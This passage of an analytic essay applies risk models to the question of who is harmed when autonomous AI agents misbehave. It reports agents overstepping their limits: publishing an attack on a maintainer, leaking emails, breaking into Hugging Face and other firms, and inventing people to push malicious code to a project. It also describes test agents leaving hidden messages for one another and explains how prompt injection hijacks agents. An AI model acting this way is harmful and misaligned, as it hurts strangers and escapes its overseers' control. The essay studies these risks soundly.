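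Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds for harm caused by agents that nobody can trace. A pool could have compensated Shambaugh without anyone finding the operator. But it wouldn't have made the operator more careful, because their share of the harm would still have been close to zero. If every user paid the same premium, careful users would help pay for the harm careless users caused.

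### Did the operator decide on the attack?

The unilateralist's curse fits this case in that nobody else had to agree before the agent started work on other people's projects. The operator also claims to have been trying to help science, which is closer to the common good than getting a place in a gym class. But the outcome wasn't the same for everyone, because the article was about one man, and as with the deleted inbox, other users' caution couldn't have prevented the harm.

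The risk accumulates for people who deal with many agents. Suppose that one rejected agent in a thousand retaliates, and that a maintainer rejects 200 a year, each with a different operator. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about 18%, even though each operator's own agent is very unlikely to attack anybody.

If the operator's account is true, they also never weighed up the attack, unlike the actors in the model. They only accepted a chance that the agent would do something like it.

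The operator arguably didn't decide to publish the attack, just as someone who lends a car to a bad driver doesn't agree to a crash. The operator also had little reason to expect such an attack, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier case outside a laboratory. Models had threatened blackmail in Anthropic's internal tests, but the company called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The unilateralist's curse depends on people overestimating the value of an act, which they can't do if the act hasn't occurred to them, so it wouldn't apply here.

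On the other hand, the operator gave the agent a public blog, didn't review what it wrote, and told it to stop asking how to respond to people. Even without foreseeing this article, they could have known that an opinionated agent might eventually publish something unfair if nobody checked its posts. The agent had been bringing comments to the operator, so the operator partly chose not to know what it would do next. The operator also accepted a risk that fell on someone else, whereas Summer Yue had risked only her own inbox.

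Each answer is right about a different decision. The operator decided to let an unsupervised agent interact with strangers, and they can be wrong about the value of that even if they never foresaw the harm. The curse could apply to this decision, because the people who run such agents will tend to be those who think most highly of them. Publishing the attack was a further step that, on this account, no person decided to take. The operator is less to blame than someone who ordered the attack, but they still chose to expose other people to the risk. Later operators will find it harder to say they didn't foresee such an attack, because the case was widely reported.

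An operator also can't use surprise as an excuse once the harm is visible. The agent told its operator about the negative reaction, and by then the operator could have read the article. The operator kept the agent running for six days after it published the attack and hasn't explained why.

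## Hijacked personal agents

MJ Rathbun's operator chose what the agent was for, but an outsider can also take over someone else's agent and use it for a different purpose. The hijacked agent keeps every permission its user gave it. The user never asked for the harm and may have given the agent only a routine task, but the outsider could do much less without those permissions.

### How text can redirect an agent

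A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads for the user as one run of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information, so a sentence in a web page, document or email can change what the agent does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes such a sentence as an indirect command that competes with the user's aim. According to the paper, the risk is built into agents like OpenClaw because they keep taking in outside material while they are able to act.

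A chatbot that reads an injected instruction may give a bad answer, but what an agent does in response depends on what its user has allowed. For this reason, *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, treats prompt injection as a problem of authorisation rather than of content filtering. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the person using the machine. In theory, an outsider could make it switch off its own security features, so a hijacking might undo a user's careful settings.

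Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent in a given year. If the agent can only manage its user's calendar, a hijacking does 100 units of harm to the user and none to anyone else. If it can also read and send email, the outsider can do another 200 units of harm to the user and 600 to the people the user writes to. The expected annual harm rises from 1 unit to 9, and the user's share of it falls from all to a third. The chance of a hijacking would probably rise too, because anyone who knows the user's email address could send text for the agent to read.

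Krebs on Security quotes Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is vulnerable to the theft of private data if it has access to such data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. A user can therefore lower the risk of theft by withholding any one of these, though an agent without access to private data can still send abuse to strangers. It would also help if the user read and approved each outgoing message.

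### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what strangers could get OpenClaw agents to do. Four of the six agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

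Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks in February 2026. Some asked for ordinary help, but Shapira and colleagues encouraged everyone to try to break the agents, for example by impersonating people or applying social pressure. Most participants were "non-owners", meaning they had no authority over the agent they were talking to.

The study reports eleven main cases and five more in which the attempted attack failed. One of the eleven was harmless, with Doug teaching Mira how to download research papers. The table below lists the other ten but leaves out how the testers got their results.

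| What happened | Who was hurt |
|---|---|
| Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a tester's secret | The owner, who had to reinstall it |
| Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine | The owner and the people who had written the emails |
| Jarvis disclosed a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details | The owner, an invented person |
| Ash and Flux messaged each other for about an hour, and Ash started background programs with no end point | The owner, whose computing resources they used |
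| Doug and Mira stored ever more data for a stranger, whose large emails then overwhelmed the mail server | The owner |
| Quinn's answers on politically sensitive topics broke off | The person asking |
| Ash deleted parts of its memory under pressure from a tester and stopped answering other people | The owner and the other people |
| Ash deleted its own files and gave administrative access to a tester posing as the owner | The owner |
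| Ash removed people from a Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down | The people it removed |
| Ash emailed its contacts a false and alarming accusation | The accused, had he existed, and the people who received it |

The owner suffered most of the harm in five of the ten cases, and other people lost something in the other five. Not all of the cases were hijackings. Quinn's answers broke off because of its model provider, and the pressure on Ash began after it publicly named six researchers without their consent, which nobody had asked it to do.

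When an agent handles email, it is hard to confine harm to the owner. Everyone who had written to Ash had an interest in who could read its mailbox, but they had no say in its permissions and probably didn't know what they were. The accusation in the last case in the table could reach readers who hadn't dealt with Ash before the study. The accused man had the name of the villain in the Book of Esther, but a tester could as easily have supplied a real person's name.

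### When the agents held firm

In the five other cases, the agents refused most of what the testers wanted. One refused to pass on a malicious announcement to other agents, even after the tester tried several disguises. Ash declined to send an email under a false name, and Jarvis declined to alter stored emails, although it had already disclosed some of them.

The remaining two refusals are less impressive. Doug and Mira rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the impostor would have controlled. In the last case, Doug refused a stranger's request to move a file, but Mira complied. After Doug warned Mira, Mira said it would stop, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files.

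An outsider can also try again after a refusal. When the tester behind the Discord removals first asked Ash to follow planted instructions, Ash refused about half the time, but it eventually complied in every case after the tester reworded them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an agent is safe from a persistent outsider.

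These cases show what can happen, but they don't show how often. Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate failure rates and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so ten harmful cases out of sixteen doesn't mean that agents fail 63% of the time. Twenty AI researchers also spent two weeks working on these agents, which doesn't happen with ordinary users' agents.

The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is not to give untrusted people direct access to its chat channels, because OpenClaw is meant for one user. The agents had unrestricted access to their machines, which departed from OpenClaw's default in February but not from the default in its April documentation. In one respect the agents were safer than many real ones, because each ran on an isolated machine instead of somebody's laptop.

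The agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions, which limits what the study can show about agents that pursue their own plans for days. But Ash carried out a stranger's request without needing anyone's approval, so the study is still relevant to granting autonomy.

### Malicious add-ons

A user can also let an attacker in by installing add-ons for the agent. OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub, offers add-ons called skills, which contain instructions and sometimes code for a task such as summarising videos. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the result on 3 February.

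Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. All but six of the malicious skills seemed to come from a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which was more than double the earlier count but a smaller share of the total, at under 8%.

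Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher early estimate from another company, Bitdefender, of about 17% of the skills it analysed. ClawHub began screening skills after these reports, but Unit 42 still found five malicious ones available between February and May, which ClawHub deleted when told. All of these companies sell protection against such threats, and Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own, so they have a financial interest in the counts. However, the deletions suggest that OpenClaw agreed about those five.

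The 341 skills could do harm only if someone installed them, and Koi doesn't say how many people did. Their share of all skills therefore doesn't show what share of users was affected.

Most of the malicious skills led the user or the agent to install ordinary data-stealing software. Approval prompts offer limited protection against this, because a user who believes a skill needs an extra program will probably approve it. Autonomy matters more when the agent installs the program itself, or when a skill acts through accounts the user is already logged in to.

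### Who the add-ons harmed

The direct victims were the users who installed the skills. The software could take their passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency, a loss that falls mostly on the users themselves. But it could also take chat logs, which include other people's messages, and files from the desktop and documents folders. On a work laptop, those files may include the employer's plans or its customers' details. Seventeen of the skills Koi found posed as tools for Google's email, calendar and document services, which many companies use.

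Contacts and employers therefore probably lost private information when such a theft succeeded on a machine that held it. None of these reports counts such losses or describes a specific case, so the evidence supports the claim that contacts and employers were exposed, but not any estimate of the damage. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that an attacker could also impersonate a user to the user's contacts, but he was describing control panels that users had left open to the internet, not add-ons.

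One skill that Unit 42 found was aimed partly at people who had never installed it. It had agents pool their users' money in its operator's digital wallet before a cryptocurrency token launched. The operator would buy first at a low price, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 describes how these buyers could lose money when the operator sold, but doesn't report that any did. Each user who joined would have made demand look a little stronger, so the harm to outside buyers would have grown roughly in proportion to the number of users.

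A hijacking at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, had a much clearer effect on outsiders. Krebs on Security reports, citing the security firm grith.ai, that Cline used an agent to sort incoming reports from the public. In January 2026 an attacker used text to redirect the agent, then exploited several other weaknesses to get an unauthorised program into an official update. The update put OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

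Like the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS, Cline's users had no say in the company's decision to give an agent autonomy. Being cautious about AI agents didn't keep this one off their machines unless they also delayed or inspected official updates.

### When one user's protection depends on another's

Cline's customers suffered because of somebody else's weak protection. Other people's weak protection can also make people less willing to pay for their own. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains this with the example of two airlines that must each decide whether to screen baggage. Screening stops a bomb in a bag that the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag transferred from the other airline, so screening protects an airline less if the other doesn't screen.

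In the model, L is the loss from an attack and c is the cost of protection. An unprotected party has a probability p of a loss that starts with itself and a probability q of passing a loss to the other party. Protection eliminates the first risk but doesn't reduce the risk of a loss passed on by the other party. Each party can lose L only once, just as an airline can lose a particular plane only once.

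The same model can describe two users, Ada and Ben, whose agents exchange messages to arrange meetings and share documents. Protecting an agent might mean isolating it and reviewing what it does, and c is the value of the time this takes. Using Kunreuther and Heal's numbers, p is 20%, q is 10%, L is 1,000 and c is 185. The expected costs are as follows.

| | Ben protects his agent | Ben doesn't |
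|---|---|---|
| Ada protects hers | Ada 185, Ben 185 | Ada 285, Ben 200 |
| Ada doesn't | Ada 200, Ben 285 | Ada 280, Ben 280 |

If Ben protects his agent, Ada protects hers too, because protection costs 185 and her expected loss without it is 200. If Ben doesn't, protection costs her 185 and leaves an expected loss of 100 from his agent, for a total of 285. Without protection, she expects to lose 200 from a direct attack and another 80 through Ben's agent, which is 100 multiplied by the 80% chance that she hasn't already suffered the loss. That totals 280, so she saves 5 by leaving her agent unprotected.

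Ben's reasoning is the same, so there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither person gains by changing their choice alone. Either both protect their agents and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. They could be stuck in the second even though both know they would each be 95 better off in the first.

Protecting her agent is worth pL, or 200, to Ada if Ben is careful, but only pL(1 − q), or 180, if he is careless. If protection costs between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria, one where both users protect their agents and one where neither does. Below 180, each user protects their agent whatever the other does, and above 200, neither does.

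These ranges need different remedies. At a cost of 185, a believable promise from Ben is enough, because Ada then wants to protect her agent and he wants to keep his promise. At 220, both would still be better off if both had protection than if neither did, but each would do even better if only the other paid for it. Ben would then gain by breaking his promise, so somebody would have to require protection, subsidise it or fine those who go without.

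Users also differ in how much they dislike checking an agent's work. If protection costs Ada 170 and Ben 210, she protects her agent and he doesn't. Her expected cost is then 270, which is less than it would be without protection, but 100 of it comes from Ben's choice.

Making Ben pay for losses that pass through his agent would give him a reason to protect it. But Kunreuther and Heal point out that finding the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, forensic experts took many months to work out which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. Ada would have a similar problem if her agent had exchanged messages with fifty others.

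### Larger groups

More airlines don't make the problem much worse, because a transferred bag can destroy only one plane. With ten airlines and the same p, q and L, an airline surrounded by careless ones would still pay up to about 181 for screening. A computer virus can infect every machine it reaches. If each unprotected machine has a 10% chance of passing a loss to each of the others, protection in a group of n careless users is worth

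pL(1 − q)^(n − 1).

This comes to about 77 with ten users and about 1 with fifty-one. Protection becomes nearly worthless to someone who will almost certainly suffer the loss anyway. Agents resemble the virus case if one hijacked agent can write to all the others. *ASTELD* warns that a malicious message in shared content can reach several agents at once.

The equilibrium in which neither user protects their agent depends on the assumption that protection doesn't work against messages from other users' agents. Suppose Ada's protection also stops a fraction r of the attacks that come through Ben's agent. If Ben leaves his own agent unprotected, protecting hers costs Ada 185 + 100(1 − r), compared with 280 for leaving it unprotected. She should then protect it whenever r is above 5%. The same is true of Ben, so above that level the equilibrium disappears.

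If r is above 20%, Ada's protection is worth more when Ben is careless than when he is careful. Similarly, Kunreuther and Heal observe that people have more reason to get vaccinated if they expect others not to, because the vaccine protects them against infection from those others.

Whether agents are more like airlines or vaccinated people depends on the precaution their users take. Avoiding unknown add-ons doesn't protect against a harmful message from a colleague's agent. Approving every outgoing email and every deletion protects against both harmful add-ons and harmful messages, because the user sees the action whatever prompted it. This works even if other users take no precautions.

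The model also treats the risks as fixed, but attackers can choose their targets. Krebs on Security describes a hacker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026 and moved on to easier targets when a system was well defended. If attackers treat agents the same way, Ada's precaution may lead some of them to target Ben instead. It would then help him less than the model implies, and could even hurt him.

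### How this differs from the curse

Ben's carelessness raises Ada's expected loss by up to 100, but she can still protect her own agent, have it ignore messages from his, or stop using an agent. Australian landowners who had decided against rabbits had no comparable option once Thomas Austin's rabbits had spread. In the unilateralist's curse, one person's action makes the others' restraint irrelevant, whereas here their restraint still gives them some protection.

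People without agents are less able to defend themselves this way. Someone whose private messages are in Ada's chat history can't take them back, and someone who gets a convincing email from her hijacked agent can only be suspicious of it. Ben's choice doesn't determine what happens to them either, but most of the precautions that could protect them are up to other people.

Self-spreading attacks would narrow the difference. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes attacks in which a hijacked agent passes the attack on to the agents it communicates with. How far such an attack spreads depends on how many others each hijacked agent hijacks on average, a number epidemiologists call R. One hijacking leads to an average of two in total, counting the first, if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9.

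Once R is above 1, a single hijacking can spread through much of the population. In the simplest epidemic model, an R of 1.5 gives one hijacked agent about a 58% chance of starting a large outbreak, which then reaches about 58% of all agents. A large population of agents that read each other's posts already exists. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues. Agents on the same model may also be hijacked by the same text, which would raise R among them.

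Shapira's agents give mixed evidence about whether this would happen. As described above, one refused to pass on the malicious announcement. But Ash, without being asked, shared with another agent the document containing a tester's planted instructions.

Even then, the user whose agent was hijacked first wouldn't have decided the outcome alone. The attack spreads only because many other agents are vulnerable too. If a little over a third of them, chosen at random, were fully protected, an R of 1.5 would fall below 1 and large outbreaks would stop. Enough careful users could therefore stop an outbreak that a careless one had started, whereas one landowner's restraint did nothing about the rabbits.

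The difference would almost disappear if an attack spread faster than people could respond, got past the available protections, and harmed everybody, for example by disabling an email service that people with and without agents use. The first user to let the attack in would then have brought about an outcome that affects everybody, though the attacker would have chosen that outcome and the user would at most have accepted the risk.

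## Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

An agent can break into a stranger's system even when no attacker has redirected it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had done so. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in its tests had tried to. All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers wanted the agents to attack only the practice targets.

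### Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and that they were looking for the answers to their test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off its usual filters, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

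According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

Hugging Face's customers suffered fairly little harm. The company's later timeline, quoted by the security writer Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company's published software was clean. A tampered model or program could have spread the harm to everyone who downloaded it.

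Most of the burden fell on Hugging Face. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. It advised users to replace their access tokens. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own machines.

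The agents also used four accounts on four other services without permission, though OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage there. The agents harmed OpenAI too. They had already knocked out one of its internal services, and they later gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI delayed some training runs as part of its response.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet and leaving each other messages, but the leaders who handled a related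 security problem in early July didn't know how significant this behavior was.

Those messages also made the agents more dangerous as a group. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the rest. The earlier formula for accumulated risk treats agents as failing independently, but here one agent's discovery helped others get in. An operator running a thousand agents that can share what they find may therefore be taking a larger risk than a thousand users with one agent each.

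### Three organisations and a public package

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations across six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests.

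In the most serious case, a made-up target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It found evidence that the company was real but carried on. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

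In the remaining case, Claude Mythos 5 harmed an organisation that neither it nor anyone else had targeted. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to the agent, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic doesn't describe what happened to the owners of the other 14.

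By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the break-ins, and they learned of them only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. Someone running an agent at home is unlikely to do that, so the victim of a similar break-in might never find out about it or know whom to ask for compensation.

### A malicious change to an open-source project

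AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of two cybersecurity exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

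In the worst of these actions, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to the project's maintainers. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the project as a "mistaken target" that the agent wrongly connected with its task. A maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access.

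AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it writes that several came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. That reliance on vigilance makes the crowded review queues at projects such as curl more worrying. A maintainer who has read forty mediocre submissions that week is more likely to miss a malicious one, so many careless users who together crowd the queue could make a rare attack by a single agent more likely to succeed.

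### From tests to ordinary use

These cases don't give a good estimate of how often a consumer's agent would break into outside systems, because the testers asked the agents to attack something and turned off safeguards that commercial versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

Many of the tasks were also extremely hard. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. AISI similarly found that faulty instructions had sometimes led an agent to treat its task as impossible within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even when their instructions were correct. Everyday tasks, such as booking a restaurant table, are rarely so hard or seemingly impossible.

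Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in twelve. Part of the gap exists because most of the 19 actions AISI counted weren't break-ins. The rest presumably comes from differences in the tasks, the models and their access to the internet. An agent that sorts email differs from both sets of tests in all three respects.

AISI wrote in August that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Andrew Bird's gym agent, which ran on an ordinary commercial model, is a partial exception, because he hadn't told it to remove anyone from the waiting list. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database behaved a little like the agents at Hugging Face, because it used a credential it had found in an unrelated file, but the data it deleted was in PocketOS's own account.

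Both agents got around an obstacle in a way their users hadn't authorised, so this behaviour also happens outside tests. Neither did anything nearly as serious as breaking into dozens of servers or inventing people to deceive a maintainer.

The safeguards may also become a less reliable dividing line. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and people can run open-source models themselves without a company's filters. OpenAI has some interest in presenting its accident as a problem others share, but the forecast is plausible.

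### What a common outcome would need

The incidents partly resemble the unilateralist's curse. One operator was enough to cause each of them, the victims had no say, and other operators' caution couldn't have protected the victims. But the harm was local. Three more conditions must hold for one actor to settle an outcome for everybody.

- The effect reaches very widely, including people with no connection to the operator.
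- Nobody can recall it once it has begun, or not before it has done most of its damage.
- People who object have no way to opt out, for example by refusing a program or switching to another service.

Thomas Austin's rabbits came close to meeting all three conditions. The 2026 incidents didn't.

| Incident | Reach | Recall | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | One company and accounts on four other services | The company rebuilt its machines, but the agents had already read private data | Customers could leave, though only afterwards |
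| The PyPI package | 15 systems | PyPI removed it in about an hour, but the agent already had one company's credentials | Anyone who didn't install it was safe |
| The open-source project | One person's isolated environment | A maintainer refused the code before it could spread | The project could say no, and did |

The entries in the middle column depend heavily on other people's work. Hugging Face, PyPI and an unpaid maintainer limited damage that somebody else's agent had started. This fits the milder, reversible form of the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

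### Publishing dangerous information

Publishing dangerous information is the agent action that comes closest to having an outcome everyone shares. If an agent posted the scientists' design for an airborne HIV, anyone could copy it, deleting the post wouldn't delete the copies, and people who had never read it would still be at risk.

During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, which nobody had asked them to do. The data was material for a cybersecurity test, so its release is unlikely to kill anyone. If the file had been more dangerous, the same action could have imposed the consequences on everyone without any person deciding to publish it.

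Most users have no such file, but an ordinary agent could plausibly find a serious flaw in widely used software, since people already use AI to look for flaws in curl. If the agent posted the flaw publicly instead of reporting it privately, any attacker could use it.

Suppose the maintainers need ten days to write a fix, and users need another twenty to install it. If someone reports the flaw privately, attackers learn of it when the fix comes out, so users are exposed for twenty days instead of the thirty that would follow a public report. Reporting it publicly by mistake therefore makes the exposure 50% longer. That is serious, but users can still eventually protect themselves by installing the fix, whereas no such update exists for a pathogen whose recipe has been released.

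Other users' agents also affect how much one publication matters. If another agent would have posted the same flaw four days later, the first user's restraint would have achieved very little, because it would only have delayed users' thirty days of exposure by four days. This feature of the curse was missing when agents deleted inboxes and databases, because each user's caution did protect something in those cases.

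### Software that copies itself

Schneier asks how the attack on Hugging Face differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got loose, and why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm in November 1988. It copied itself between computers on the early internet, spread much faster than he had intended, and disrupted thousands of machines.

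Switching off Morris's own computer wouldn't have stopped the worm, because every copy could make more. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's tests depended on models OpenAI was running, so the company could stop them by ending the tests, however many outside servers they had reached. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out of the test environment. The PyPI package ran on computers that downloaded it, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as copying itself from those computers to others.

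Most personal agents also depend on a company's model, which gives the company a way to stop them if the user doesn't. That protection would fail if an agent released a program that spread by itself, or if it could install a capable model on the machines it broke into.

Even a worm wouldn't necessarily meet the other conditions. The Morris worm could infect only certain kinds of computer running certain versions of Unix, and administrators had largely removed it within days. People with other computers had in effect opted out without knowing it. A worm would come closer to producing a common outcome if it disabled something people can't easily do without, such as a payment system, because owning a safe computer would then be little help.

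### An act that nobody proposed

The break-in also differs from the curse in a more basic way, which would remain even if an agent's mistake did affect everyone. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the actors have all considered the initiative, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have considered breaking into Hugging Face. If the company had asked its staff about the idea, even the most optimistic would presumably have put its value far below zero. Under the model, there would then be no break-in, however many companies were running tests.

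According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the answer they needed and kept going because they had misread how the company would score the test, so the intrusion didn't help them. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The testers had decided to run agents that carried some chance of doing something like this. They don't seem to have been unusually optimistic about that risk. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in such tests, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Two AI developers and a government institute had related accidents within about four months, which suggests a shared habit more than an unusual mistake by one organization.

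Better judgment affects the two problems differently. In the earlier example, where errors had a standard deviation of 1, ten actors had an 82% chance of wrongly launching an initiative worth −1. Halving their errors reduces that chance to about 21%, and halving them again reduces it to about 0.03%. Actors who knew the true value would never launch the initiative.

Suppose 1,000 organisations are each deciding whether to run a test that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each organisation counts all the expected harm of its own test, including harm to strangers, and the test's true value net of that harm is +1. If the errors in their estimates again have a standard deviation of 1, about 841 organisations go ahead, and the chance of at least one disaster is about 57%. If they all estimate perfectly, all 1,000 go ahead and the chance rises to about 63%. Better estimates make a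 disaster more likely here because the organisations that had wrongly held back now run the test too.

The example assumes that every test was worth its risk, so someone could reply that this isn't a problem. If each test were instead worth −1, about 159 organisations would go ahead by mistake, with a 15% chance of disaster, and perfect judgment would reduce both figures to zero. Careful estimates can therefore remove the risk that comes from overoptimism about granting autonomy, but not the risk that people accept knowingly.

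A very small risk is also hard to estimate well. After n independent runs without an incident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of an incident per run is below about 3/n. If all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs had passed without an incident, Anthropic could have ruled out only a chance above roughly one in 47,000. Ruling out a chance above one in ten million would take about 30 million such runs. A user who has given an agent one task a day for a year without trouble can rule out only a chance above about one in 120 per task, and only for tasks like the ones it has already done.

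OpenAI could have estimated the risk more accurately, because some of its staff had seen the warning signs in May. Sharing that information would have helped, much as pooling information helps actors in the unilateralist's curse. But a more accurate estimate prevents an accident only if somebody then cancels the test or makes it safer.

AISI is tightening its control of agents' internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic thinks its models probably would have stayed off the internet if their instructions had made clear which systems were off limits. Precautions like these make an agent less likely to do something nobody proposed. They do little to stop a scientist who wrongly decides, after weighing it up, to release a dangerous virus, because a perfectly obedient agent would publish it as asked.

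## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user's permission is enough

Hugging Face had no chance to refuse OpenAI's agents before they broke in, but Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store before any had arrived. The agents came anyway because Amazon's own customers had sent them. The resulting lawsuit produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally enter online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

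### A customer's agent in Amazon's store

Perplexity's Comet browser, released in 2025, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next. It can work inside the user's password-protected account and place orders there.

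Much of the dispute is about disclosure. Browsers send websites a line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the agent from a human customer or block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon had blocked the agent once.

Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into its store. Amazon sued a few days later, in November, under a California law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year as a result. Amazon argued that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick, according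 to the complaint quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case first, thought it was a close call. On 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She wrote that Amazon had strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and Amazon.

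The judge had a precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook with its users' agreement, and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as holding that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if users have willingly shared their login details.

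Appeals judges put Chesney's order on hold before it took effect, and on 4 August a panel of three cancelled it. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to people and companies, and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the user's browser, which exchanged data with Amazon, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the agent's help.

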